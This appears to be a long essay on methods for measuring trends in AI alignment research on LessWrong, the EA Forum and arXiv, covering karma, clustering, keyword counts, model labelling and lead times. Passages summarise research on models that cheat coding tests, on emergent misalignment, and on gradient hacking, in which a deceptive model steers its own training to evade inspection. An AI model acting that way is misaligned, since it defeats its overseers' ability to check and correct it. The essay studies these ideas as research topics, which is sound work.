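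Voting systems can also differ. LessWrong's *Site Meta* page lists a January 2022 post asking users whether they wanted quadratic voting in the final phase. In quadratic voting, each voter has a limited budget of points, and giving a post n votes uses n² of them. With 100 points, a voter could give 10 votes to one post or 5 votes each to four posts. Ordinary karma has no such budget for strong votes, so a reader can give one to every post they like.

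To see how closely karma matches the review, an analyst can rank a year's posts by each and calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a value around 0 means one doesn't help predict the other. If the review puts the five posts with the most karma in the order 3, 1, 2, 5, 4, the differences in rank are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The posts that move furthest are often more informative than the correlation. If most of the posts that rank lower in the review than by karma are about one topic, such as newly released models, their karma probably reflected the news.

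Karma and review rankings aren't independent. Voters are more likely to remember a post that was popular when it came out, and they may look at its karma before voting. Posts that nobody nominates for the review don't get a score, so the comparison leaves out many of the posts that karma might have underrated. Posts from 2025 aren't reviewed until the end of 2026, so the review is a good source on which older alignment posts the community still values, but not on current trends.

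### Grades from language models

Language models can grade far more posts than a yearly vote can cover. Alejandro Botas tried this on the EA Forum in a project with Matt Brooks and Rob Gordon. He gave a model every fourth post since the start of 2024, along with a grading guide and context from earlier related posts. The model scored each post from 1 to 10 on qualities such as how sound its reasoning was, how well its evidence supported its claims, and whether it had the right amount of detail. It also gave an overall grade for epistemic quality, or how well the post helps readers form accurate beliefs.

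The overall grades were positively correlated with karma. With a simple prompt, grades from more capable models in the GPT-5 series agreed more closely with karma. A more careful prompt also increased the agreement for GPT-5 mini. Botas concluded that the grades probably track quality to some extent.

He called karma a flawed stand-in for quality and said a better test would be to have philosophers grade the same posts with the same guide. He also saw other possible explanations for the correlation. For example, a post's text often reveals who wrote it, and a well-known author may get more karma regardless of quality. He was less worried that the models had memorised the scores, because the correlation was about the same for posts from before and after the models' training data ended. The grading left out truthfulness because it was too hard to turn into a workable instruction.

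The study doesn't settle whether karma measures quality, because Botas used karma to judge the graders. If better models agree more with karma, they may be getting better at recognising good arguments, or at recognising what EA Forum readers like. Someone would have to show by other means that the grades are accurate before using them as evidence for karma. The grades can already help people find posts the forum may have overlooked, which was one of the uses Botas suggested. A topic with many high grades and little karma would be a good place to start reading.

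### What comments add

Writing a comment takes more effort than voting, and the text shows what the person was reacting to. Comment counts also rank posts differently from karma. "What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI" has the eighth-highest karma of any LessWrong post from 2025, with 495 points, but only 17 comments. Of the fifty posts with the most karma that year, just one has fewer comments. "How to Make Superbabies" has 637 points and 360 comments, the most comments of any post in the fifty. Readers may have found much more to dispute in a proposal for genetically enhancing children than in a report about meetings with politicians.

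A single post can skew comment counts even more than it skews karma totals. In a sample of eight posts from LessWrong's *Site Meta* page, an April 2023 post about a moderation dispute has 560 of the 848 comments (66%) but only 52 of the 871 karma points (6%). The posts have a mean of 106 comments and a median of 36.5. A high ratio of comments to karma is a useful sign that a post may have started an argument, and Hacker News reportedly uses something similar to detect flame wars.

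Counting distinct commenters gives a better idea of how far interest spread than counting comments, because two people who reply to each other fifty times add a hundred comments to the total. Brooks used a more elaborate measure on EA Forum data from 2024 and 2025, ranking authors with PageRank, the method Google developed for web pages. Each comment counts as a link from the commenter to the post's author, and an author scores higher if the people who comment on their posts attract many comments themselves. Vasco Grilo, one of the top authors, scored 8.9 times as high as the 37th-ranked author, which suggests that the number of comments on a topic could depend heavily on whether one of a few people wrote about it.

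Posts about the community have an advantage in both comments and karma because nearly everyone on a forum can have an opinion about the forum and the people on it. Suppose a site has 1,000 readers, all of whom follow community affairs and 150 of whom follow animal welfare. If a tenth of the interested readers upvote a good post on each topic, the community post gets 100 votes and the animal welfare post gets 15, even though readers valued both equally. All ten of the EA Forum's highest-karma posts from 2022 were about the community, even though community posts received less than a third of that year's karma.

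### The EA Forum in 2023

*EA EDA* (2024) compares the different measures for a full year of the EA Forum. The author downloaded the forum's posts on 6 May 2024, selected those from 2023, and ranked topics by their number of posts, by the comments people made on those posts that year, and by the posts' total karma. Six topics made the top five on at least one of these measures:

| Topic | Rank by posts | Rank by comments | Rank by karma |
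|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Building effective altruism | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Community | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Existential risk | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Cause prioritization | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Criticism of work in effective altruism | below 10 | 5 | below 10 |

In 2023, AI safety was the forum's main interest as measured by number of posts, but the forum's own community ranked higher by comments and by karma. AI safety had more posts than either of the two community topics but less total karma, so its average post received less karma than theirs. Some of the same posts probably counted toward both community topics, and toward the criticism topics as well.

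Two other criticism topics made the top ten for comments, but none appeared in the top ten for posts or karma. There weren't many critical posts, but people argued about them at length. Among topics with at least 20 posts, three kinds of criticism were also in the top five for average karma. "Large Language Models" had the fourth-lowest average and "Decision theory" the seventh-lowest. The author warned that these averages reflect engagement more than approval. Decision theory's average could be low because few readers can follow it, so it doesn't show that those who can were unimpressed.

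The year was also unusual because it began in the aftermath of FTX's collapse, and several other controversies followed within weeks. These prompted so much discussion that the forum team moved community posts off the front page. Comments then fell quickly until about May. From March onwards, AI safety had the largest share of posts, probably because of the release of GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. A ranking for the whole year combines these two periods, and community topics might not have led in comments if the count had started in March.

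Karma on posts leaves out much of the voting. In 2023 there were about 6.9 comments per post, and the average post had about 4.6 times the karma of the average comment, so comments received around 60% of all karma on the forum. This may explain why the users who gained the most karma were mainly frequent commenters. To include all the votes on a topic, an analyst has to download the comments as well, and then decide whether a popular comment on a post about AI safety is itself about AI safety.

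### Choosing a measure

Each measure is best suited to a different question about a topic:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How do readers receive a typical post on it? | Median karma percentile within the year |
| How much approval did it draw altogether? | Total karma, with and without the top post |
| How many readers reacted to it? | Number of votes |
| What do Alignment Forum members value? | Alignment Forum karma |
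| What do people want to discuss or dispute? | Number of different commenters |
| What do users still value a year or more later? | Annual review votes |

Karma and comment counts are more useful alongside the number of posts, because writers' and readers' interest in a topic don't always change together. If posts on a topic double while their median percentile falls from 60 to 40, more people want to write about it, but readers now prefer other subjects. If there are fewer posts and their percentile rises, readers may still want the topic after most of its writers have moved on, or only its best writers may be left. Counting the authors in both years and checking how their earlier posts scored would help distinguish these two explanations.

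## Finding topics from the text of posts

To count posts, karma or comments by topic, an analyst has to know which posts belong to each topic. A tag works only if someone has applied it, and the names that taggers prefer change over time. A program can instead group thousands of posts by comparing their text, and it will use the same rule for a post from 2013 as for one from 2023.

### From texts to groups

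An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Texts with similar content get similar lists. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, so the distance between two posts indicates how different they are. Two posts about AI systems that exploit flaws in their training objective can be close together even if one uses the term "reward hacking" and the other "specification gaming".

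The main study to use embeddings on alignment research came out of AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms research teams. Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) released the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, a collection of alignment texts, along with the code that gathered them. The accompanying analysis, *Understanding AI Alignment Research*, used the two largest sources that didn't duplicate each other. These were 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, where researchers can publish papers without waiting for peer review.

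The team used each paper's title and abstract. Forum posts rarely have abstracts, so the team used their titles and opening paragraphs instead. It fed each text to SPECTER, a model the Allen Institute for AI had trained on scientific papers, which converted the text into 768 numbers.

It then sorted the texts with k-means, a standard method for dividing data into k groups. K-means starts with k provisional centres and assigns each text to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average position of its texts, reassigns the texts, and repeats this until no text changes group. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

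total spread = sum over all texts of (distance from the text to its group's centre)²

The analyst has to choose k, the number of groups. Choosing the k with the smallest spread doesn't work, because adding groups can always reduce the spread until every text has its own group and the spread is zero. Suppose that four posts lie at positions 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line. With one group the spread is 65, with two it is 1, and with three it is 0.5. The second group reduces the spread by 64 and the third by only 0.5, so two is a sensible choice. People call this the elbow method because a plot of the spread against k bends sharply at that point. Kirchner and colleagues made such a plot and chose five groups.

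They also drew a two-dimensional map of the texts, only for display, using UMAP, a method that shortens long lists of numbers while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. When a reader asked whether sorting texts by their position on the map might lose information, the team replied that k-means had used all 768 numbers. The groups therefore overlap slightly on the map.

### The five groups

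K-means produces unlabeled groups, so the researchers skimmed the articles in each group, considered what its most prolific authors usually worked on, and then chose a name.

| Group | Subject |
|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning |
| Alignment foundations | Clearer concepts and formal theory for alignment |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models |
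| AI governance | How humanity can handle the transition to advanced AI |
| Value alignment | Working out what people want and keeping AI systems from acting against it |

Alignment foundations includes most of the field's founding work, so it made up much of the early literature. Its share shrank as the other groups grew. As with tags, a shrinking share doesn't mean that people were writing less about it.

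Alignment foundations consists largely of conceptual work, meaning research that uses argument, definition or informal mathematics instead of experiment. Most of it was on the Alignment Forum, while the arXiv papers were concentrated in the more applied groups. But the forum supplied about three quarters of all the texts, so only a share well above 75% shows that forum posts are overrepresented in a group.

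The embeddings may also exaggerate the split. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that differences in formatting between forum posts and papers bias the results. SPECTER was trained on papers, and a blog post that opens with a story looks different from an abstract about the same problem. One reader noticed that one direction on the map seemed to correspond to writing style, from academic papers to blog posts.

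The group sizes add up to 3,201 articles, 356 more than the 2,845 posts and papers in the source table. Overlap between groups can't explain the difference, because k-means puts every text in exactly one group. The arXiv papers that the team found later can't explain it either, because the team confirmed adding them after the grouping.

The two tables most likely describe different versions of the data. According to the dataset's documentation, the source table describes version 1.0, from 4 June 2022. The grouping may have used a copy with more articles or with duplicates that the team later removed. Alignment foundations has 988 articles, or 31% of the 3,201. Its correct share would be 22% if all 356 extra articles were in that group and 35% if none were. The group is large either way, but a change of a few percentage points in its share would mean little until someone resolves the mismatch.

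### How few people wrote the articles

Stuart Armstrong is credited with 154 of the 988 articles in alignment foundations, and the next two authors with 95 and 94. These three people account for up to 35% of the articles, or slightly less if they wrote some of them together. Across both sources, six researchers had more than 60 articles each.

To compare the groups, Kirchner and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

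G = sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs of authors / (2 × n² × mean)

Here xᵢ is the number of articles by author i, and n is the number of authors. If four authors have written 3 articles each, G is 0. If three have written 1 each and the fourth has written 9, the differences add up to 48 and the mean is still 3, so G = 48 / (2 × 16 × 3) = 0.5. G is close to 1 when one of many authors has written nearly everything. Alignment foundations had the highest coefficient of the five groups.

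Without Armstrong's 154 articles, alignment foundations' share of the articles would fall from 31% to 27%, and without the articles by all three authors it would fall to about 23%. That is still a large share, so the finding that people wrote a lot about foundations doesn't depend on any one of the three, though a rise or fall from one year to the next easily could.

Authorship also makes the groups harder to interpret. The most prolific authors differed a lot from group to group, apart from Armstrong, who published heavily in all five. The team took this as a sign that an article's author is a strong indicator of its research direction. But the embeddings may have picked up authors' habits of phrasing as well as their subjects. An analyst could test this by removing one prolific author's articles, running k-means again and checking whether the other articles stay in the same groups.

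### A false decline in arXiv papers

The team's first chart showed rapid growth on the Alignment Forum and a drop in arXiv papers after 2019. The drop surprised the team, who suspected a problem in how they had collected the papers rather than a real shift by alignment researchers from papers to forum posts.

The team started from a bibliography of AI safety research from early 2020 and added papers from other lists, many of them just as old, or by its own judgement. Lists that old can't include papers from 2021, so the count was bound to fall whether or not researchers were publishing less. The team was also strict about what it added, to keep out irrelevant papers.

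To find the missing papers, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that scores each paper from 0 to 1 on how much it resembles alignment research. They gave it two sets of examples, papers from their alignment collection and the papers those cited. The second set makes the task fairly hard, because alignment papers often cite work on closely related subjects.

The classifier had an AUC of 0.75, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen alignment paper higher than a randomly chosen cited paper about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team then scored the papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those above 75%. They chose this cutoff by looking at the scores of Alignment Forum posts and skimming papers. With the new papers included, the arXiv curve rose about as fast as the forum's.

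The correction is convincing about the decline, because the old lists explain the drop by themselves and would do so even with a much worse classifier. The new curve's slope is far less certain. If 1% of unrelated papers score above the cutoff, and the section grows from 5,000 unrelated papers in one year to 15,000 a few years later, false matches grow from 50 to 150. The chart then shows 100 additional papers without any additional alignment research. The chart also misses papers that appear only in arXiv's other sections, and it may miss newer alignment papers that use vocabulary the classifier never learned.

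Anyone with the dataset can check how much the slope depends on the cutoff, because the records for arXiv papers include the classifier's score. If the curve rises at about the same rate with a cutoff of 90%, false matches near the threshold aren't causing the rise. Reading 50 of the added papers from an early year and 50 from a late one would also help show how many are really about alignment.

The missing papers had affected the map of topics as well as the yearly counts. In the original data, alignment foundations looked largely disconnected from the applied groups, partly because the collection was incomplete. When the team added the new papers, the groups were still distinct, but some of the papers filled the gap between alignment foundations and agent alignment. The team didn't run k-means again on the larger dataset and acknowledged that the groups might have changed slightly if it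 had.

The same mistake is easy to repeat with the dataset's successor, which volunteers at StampyAI maintain. In the comments under *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, one of the dataset's maintainers says the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, is out of date. Someone who charted that copy without checking when collection stopped could mistake the missing data for a decline.

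### What groups of similar texts can't show

Five groups were one reasonable choice among many. Brooks, who ranked the EA Forum's authors, also sorted its posts from 2024 and 2025 into 2, 5, 12, 30 and 60 groups. He grouped them from scratch each time instead of subdividing the larger groups, so one of the 12 groups might contain posts from several of the 5. A trend that appears with one number of groups can disappear with another. For example, if posts about interpretability double while posts about training language models halve, a single group containing both may look flat. It's worth running the analysis with several numbers of groups and reporting only the trends that persist.

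Posts with similar wording can also differ in method or opinion. Brooks used embeddings of comments to find "twins" on the EA Forum, and explained that twins might write in similar ways, write about similar topics, or both. On LessWrong, an essay defending shard theory and an essay calling it hopeless would use many of the same terms and probably end up in the same group. This is fine for measuring attention, since both authors spent time on the theory, but growth in the group doesn't imply growing support.

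Short posts that link to longer documents are also a problem. An embedding of ARC's brief post about eliciting latent knowledge represents the announcement and not the linked report, so it may not be close to posts that discuss that topic in detail.

Groups from 2022 also can't show topics that emerged later. In August 2026, LessWrong had 102 posts under "Activation Engineering", which means steering a model by changing its internal activity while it runs. K-means would assign each of these posts to the closest of the five old centres, probably tool alignment in most cases. That group would grow, and the chart wouldn't show why. Running k-means again on all the posts could create a group for the new topic, but it could also move older posts between groups and so change the counts for past years.

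A practical compromise is to use the old centres to extend the old chart and to group the recent posts separately to look for new topics. Posts unusually far from every old centre are a good place to begin.

### Counting keywords

A simpler method is to count how many texts contain a word or phrase:

keyword share = texts in the period that contain the keyword / all texts in the period

A keyword count is easy to verify, unlike an embedding, because anyone can search for the word and read the results. Counting the texts that contain the word is usually better than counting its occurrences, since one long comment might use it forty times.

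Brooks adapted an existing tool to make a version of Google Trends for the EA Forum. He found few notable trends apart from a rise in the keywords "soil", "nematode" and "mites". In July 2025, "nematode" (a tiny worm) was more popular than "existential risk". He attributed this to people concerned about animal suffering becoming more vocal as effective altruism shifted towards AI safety.

A keyword search finds writing about nematodes more reliably than writing about existential risk. Someone writing about nematodes almost has to use the word, but someone discussing existential risk could write "x-risk", "extinction" or "AI takeover" instead, and a count of the full phrase would miss all of these. The number of different people who used each keyword also matters, since one user, Vasco Grilo, wrote 1,134 of the comments.

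Brooks also had a language model write a one-sentence summary of each month. The summary for July 2025 describes a big conversation about careers and a shift towards treating short AI timelines as background to every other cause. It doesn't mention nematodes. Neither the summaries nor the keyword counts reliably rank what people cared about, because the summaries reflect the model's judgement of what stood out and the counts pick up a word however minor the discussion around it.

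Keyword counts on LessWrong include false matches when a topic's name is also an ordinary word. "Debate" can mean the alignment method or any argument, and "control" is an even more common word. Searching for a phrase such as "AI safety via debate" avoids most false matches but misses posts that use only the short name. Keyword counts work much better for distinctive terms like "sparse autoencoder", provided the analyst includes the plural and the abbreviation.

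### Applying written definitions

An analyst can also define the categories in advance, rather than letting a program form them, and have people or a language model assign each text to one. *From Paperclips to Bombs* studied 884 LessWrong posts from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to see how the forum's discussion of AI risk had changed. The researchers first read the posts themselves and found that two main ways of framing the risk coexisted on the forum, one of which they called "abstract AI risk".

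Readers can recognise a framing that no tag or keyword captures, but the study still relied on tags to select its posts. It used "ai-risk" and "alignment". If the second is LessWrong's "AI Alignment" tag, which had only 8 posts in August 2026, nearly all the posts must have come from the first. A post about deceptive models would be missing if it lacked the risk tag. The dates also make it hard to attribute changes to ChatGPT. The first year includes Yudkowsky's pessimistic essays of 2022, and the second includes the stricter moderation of April 2023.

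Language models can do this kind of sorting on collections far too large to read. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used one to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. The model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it one main class: AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva wrote the definitions, so the model didn't have to infer from the data what counts as safety.

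Under those definitions, research on interpreting highly capable systems counts as safety, while research on explaining narrow or deployed models counts as reliability. A paper that explains a small language model could plausibly go in either class, so a different rule for such papers would change the size of the safety class even if the research itself stayed the same.

By Silva's count, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 because the rest of safety research grew. Over the same period, safety papers at these conferences grew from about 35 to about 1,290, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Agent foundations' shares therefore correspond to about 6 papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025.

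A model can label only the texts an analyst has collected. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, and a citation search found roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's model Claude then read about 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers. The author warns that it favours work connected to the initial papers and underrepresents blog posts, which this kind of search rarely finds. After readers asked for more LessWrong posts, the author began working on a way to include them.

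To save money, the author also switched from Claude Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 4.6, which did about 70% of the work. The switch matters little to someone looking for papers to read, but it could matter a lot to someone measuring a trend. If one model labelled most of the older papers and the other most of the newer ones, a difference between the models could look like a change in the field.

Models also make things up. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a yearly guide to the field, used a language model to sort more than 3,000 links before people selected about 800 of them. A member of one organisation in the review pointed out that its three listed publications had correct links but invented titles, and that a listed critique, whose web address was a placeholder, didn't exist. Human editors had missed these errors, so a quick look through the results isn't enough to catch them. The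 number of links in the review is also a poor measure of growth, because the reviewers attributed the increase from about 300 the year before partly to having looked harder.

For labels, an analyst can estimate the error rates and correct for them. This takes a random sample of posts that people have classified by hand, from which the analyst calculates the model's recall and its false positive rate (the fraction of irrelevant posts that it labels). Then

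true share = (labelled share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose a model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, and a forum has 1,000 posts each year. If 30 posts are relevant in the first year, the model labels 27 of them as relevant, along with about 19 others, for a total of 46. If 60 are relevant in the second year, it labels 54 of them and about 19 others, for a total of 73. The number of relevant posts has doubled, but the number of labelled posts has risen by only about 57%. Putting the labelled shares of 4.64% and 7.28% into the formula gives the correct shares, 3% and 6%.

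The correction works only if the error rates are right for each year, and they may not be. A model could do worse on posts from 2012, when authors used different terms, or on posts about an idea that is newer than its training data. The hand-classified sample should therefore include posts from both ends of the period. When a company retires the model, it's safer to run the replacement on the whole archive than only on new posts.

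## Work the forums record before or instead of publication

Silva's classification of safety research covers only papers accepted by conferences. It leaves out arguments that nobody turned into a paper and experiments that didn't work, and a count of arXiv preprints leaves out many of these too. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum contain a good deal of this work because authors can post rough ideas as soon as they have them. Some of it later becomes papers, so a topic may also appear on the forums some months before it appears in publication databases.

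### What people post but don't publish

Journals and conferences mostly publish results, so research plans seldom become papers. In August 2026, LessWrong's tag index listed 270 posts under "Research Agendas". These plans can show where people intend to work next, though many come to nothing.

Researchers also post results that are too incomplete or too negative for a journal. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes a failed attempt to build simple networks that manipulate their own training. The author warned that the failure might reflect a lack of creativity rather than the difficulty of the problem. *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking*, from the open research group EleutherAI, summarises a long chat discussion among members who tried something similar. They found no good examples and no proof that examples can't exist. A conference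 would be unlikely to accept either write-up, but both are useful to anyone considering another attempt.

Publication databases also miss most criticism, because reviewers usually send their objections to authors in private. On the forums, the objections and replies are public. For example, a reader's suggestion under *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post about a model that learns to cheat on coding tests, led the team to look again at the model's written reasoning. One author sampled ten examples and found that only two were as suspicious as those in the post. According to a comment on the post, the team then did a fuller analysis and found that half of the examples mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test case as incorrect. The team added the analysis to the post and released the data, but forum statistics count the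 exchange as only a few comments.

People also explain on the forums why they are leaving a line of work, as Google DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders in March 2025. A list of papers would show a later drop in papers on that method but not the reason for it. LessWrong had 233 posts tagged "Postmortems & Retrospectives", but that tag isn't specific to alignment, so alignment researchers probably wrote far fewer such accounts.

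### Three lead times

A topic's lead time is the time between the first substantial forum post on it and the first arXiv paper. Measuring it requires deciding which post and which paper count as first. In each of these cases, the post and the paper also differ in content.

**Sparse autoencoders.** Neural networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, by letting the features overlap. This makes it hard to read off what a single neuron does. In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tried to separate the features by training a second, small network to reconstruct a network's activity with only a few of its units active at a time. They tested this on artificial data made from features they had chosen themselves, so they could check whether the method found them. For each true feature, they took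 the most similar learned feature and then averaged the similarities:

recovery = sum over true features of (highest cosine similarity to any learned feature) / number of true features

A value of 1 means the method found every feature. The method scored close to 1 even when it could learn up to eight times as many features as there were. On a small language model, where nobody knows the true features, the results looked different enough that the team couldn't tell whether the method had worked. The three researchers called their results preliminary and shared them early so that others could start on the problem.

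On 30 April 2023, *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (Sharkey, 2023) linked to slides on a very small language model whose results looked more like those from the artificial data. In *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, another team repeated the artificial-data experiment and released its own code because the original code was proprietary. The team also mentioned replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai.

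*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) followed in September 2023, about nine months after the first post, and moved the work from artificial data to real language models. Since Cunningham and colleagues couldn't compare the learned features with known ones, they used automated scores for how interpretable each feature was. In a few case studies, they also showed that individual features had predictable effects on what the model wrote. Of the paper's five authors, only Sharkey had co-written the original post, and Cunningham had support from the MATS training programme, so the post had drawn in new people by then.

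In May 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues posted a way to steer a language model's output, called **activation steering**. They recorded the activity that two contrasting words, such as "Love" and "Hate", produce in the model, and added the difference while the model was completing a sentence. GPT-2 normally completed "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the "Love" difference added, it continued with a declaration of love. The post included many similar examples and a few failed attempts.

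Turner and colleagues released the paper in August 2023, about three months later. In *ActAdd*, the forum post that announced it, they described the paper as a full write-up of the earlier work with "a few systematic tests" added. The first version tested GPT-2 on two public datasets. The current version, retitled *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), reports results on newer models, including LLaMA-3, which Meta released in 2024. The paper's main arXiv page shows the latest version, so readers who want to know what the paper added in August 2023 have to open the first one.

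**Self-fulfilling misalignment.** On 2 March 2025, Turner posted *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* under his username, TurnTrout (2025). The forum entry is a link to an essay on his own website. He suggested that AI models might learn to misbehave from text predicting that AI will misbehave. He asked for a dataset to measure the effect in existing models, then small-scale tests of remedies and, if those went well, large-scale tests at an AI company.

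A reader commenting on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* suggested training a finished model on pessimistic documents to see whether it got worse. The reply was that quite similar evidence already existed, and that mixing such text into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, would be more interesting. In a related experiment, Anthropic had studied whether documents about models that cheat for reward make a model more likely to cheat. It published the work on its own research blog, so a search of arXiv or the forums could miss it.

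The pretraining experiment appeared on arXiv on 15 January 2026, ten and a half months after Turner's post. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the text about AI. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned:

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the added text | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
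|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The results support Turner's hypothesis, but the added documents about misaligned AI had no measurable effect outside the scenarios they covered. Adding examples of good behaviour worked much better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues credit the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" to Turner, who isn't an author of the paper. The paper is also in the programme of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, under the title *Alignment Pretraining*. A count of conference papers alone, like Silva's, would therefore give the topic a later date than the paper's arXiv date.

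| Topic | First substantial post | First arXiv paper | Lead time | Who wrote the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | December 2022 | September 2023 | About 9 months | One of the post's authors and four others |
| Activation steering | May 2023 | August 2023 | About 3 months | The team behind the post |
| Self-fulfilling misalignment | 2 March 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 10.5 months | Other people |

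The lead time was shortest, at three months, for the team that wrote up its own work. Its post was nearly a draft of the paper, so the three months mostly measure how long the team took to extend and finish it. In the other two cases, new people had to take up the problem, which is closer to what analysts mean by growing interest. All three lead times also depend on where the history starts. Sparse coding, the family of methods behind sparse autoencoders, goes back to the 1990s, and only its use on language models was new to the forum.

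Researchers may still cite a forum post after the work appears in a paper. In April 2026, *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* cited both the 2022 forum post and the 2023 paper. An analyst could search papers' reference lists for "LessWrong" and "Alignment Forum" to find posts that influenced published research, but this would miss posts that authors read and didn't cite.

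### Posts that announce papers

Many research posts appear no earlier than the corresponding paper. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term "mesa-optimization", is dated 11 June 2019 and appeared as a series of forum posts at about the same time. Forum users discussed the idea for years afterwards, but anyone watching arXiv would have found it just as early.

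A more recent example is "Emergent Misalignment", which reports that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. The LessWrong post went up on 25 February 2025 and has 334 karma and 92 comments. Willison quoted the paper the same day in a blog post, *Emergent Misalignment*. The LessWrong post's karma and comments measure how the site's readers received a finished paper.

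A topic can have both kinds of post. An analyst who searched for the first forum post with the same title as the activation steering paper would find *ActAdd* and wrongly conclude that the work had not appeared on the forum before the paper, because the May post has a different title. Phrases like "we wrote up" and links to arXiv help identify announcements, which often lead back to the earlier post.

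### Ideas that stayed on the forums

Some ideas, such as gradient hacking, attract forum posts for years without much published research. Training adjusts a network in small steps, each in the direction that most improves its performance. Gradient hacking began as a footnote in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which suggested that a model with its own goals might behave in ways that steer these adjustments so that training doesn't change those goals.

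Hubinger (2019) expanded this into a post, *Gradient hacking*, because hardly anyone had discussed it. In his main example, developers have the resources to inspect a model only once, at the end of training. A deceptive model with this information could steer its training towards a version that still behaves deceptively but no longer reasons about deception, so the inspection would find no deceptive reasoning. Hubinger proposed inspecting the model throughout training instead. The post contains no experiment or proof.

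The discussion that followed was also mostly on the forums. *Thoughts on gradient hacking* lists later links from posts dated December 2021, February and June 2022, and May 2023, including one with definitions and examples. In the comments on Hubinger's post, a reviewer who was working with him to look for experimental evidence thought the problem important but complained that the presentation lacked detail, which left it open to attack and confusion. By August 2026 the "Gradient Hacking" tag had only 40 posts, so gradient hacking was a small topic even on LessWrong.

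Some papers mention gradient hacking without naming it in their titles, so a search of titles would miss them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), published five years after Hubinger's post, calls the abilities a model would need for gradient hacking "understudied". *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studies a different problem and cites the post as a related conceptual idea.

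Simulator theory moved from the forums to a journal faster. It is the view that a language model is better understood as simulating many possible characters than as a single agent with its own goals. A pseudonymous author, janus, set it out on LessWrong in September 2022, and its tag there had 144 posts by August 2026. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and two co-authors published an article in *Nature* that explains chatbots in similar terms, as systems that play roles. Most discussion under the name "simulator theory" has still stayed on the forums. The *Nature* article uses "role play" in its title, so a keyword search for the forum's term could miss it and wrongly suggest that the idea had stayed there too.

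### Whether forum activity predicts papers

The three lead-time cases can't show that forum activity predicts publication, since each was chosen because a paper appeared. To test the claim, an analyst would need to list the topics people were discussing on the forums at some date, follow all of them for several years, and compare the heavily discussed ones with the rest:

lift = share of heavily discussed topics that led to papers / share of other topics that led to papers

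Suppose 12 of 20 heavily discussed topics lead to papers within three years. If 48 of 80 little-discussed topics do too, both shares are 60% and the lift is 1, so knowing how much people discussed a topic doesn't help predict whether it will lead to a paper. If only 16 of the 80 do, their share is 20% and the lift is 3. Someone who looked only at the 12 successes couldn't tell these two cases apart.

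Nobody seems to have published such a study, so the number of heavily discussed topics that never led to papers is unknown. The *AI Alignment Research Dataset* would be a reasonable place to start, since it includes both forum posts and papers. The list of topics should come from a copy of the tag index saved at the starting date, so that it doesn't include tags created later. The analyst would have to exclude posts that announce papers, because those posts result from the papers they would be used to predict. The analyst would also need a rule for what counts as a paper on the topic, since a topic's name may change between the forums and the papers, as it did with simulator theory.

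The counts available so far give the claim little support. At the end of 2022, a ranking by number of posts would have put eliciting latent knowledge far ahead of sparse autoencoders, which had a single post. The sparse autoencoder paper came out nine months later, and most of the forum posts on the topic came after it. The early signal was in the content of that one post and would barely have shown in a chart of tag counts. "Emergent Misalignment" had only 14 tagged posts in August 2026, despite the attention its announcement received.

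These examples are as selective as the lead-time cases, so they don't refute the claim either. Forum activity may still help predict how many papers will follow the first one on a topic. Researchers who see a hundred posts about a method have more ideas to build on and more potential collaborators than those who see one.

### Forum or arXiv

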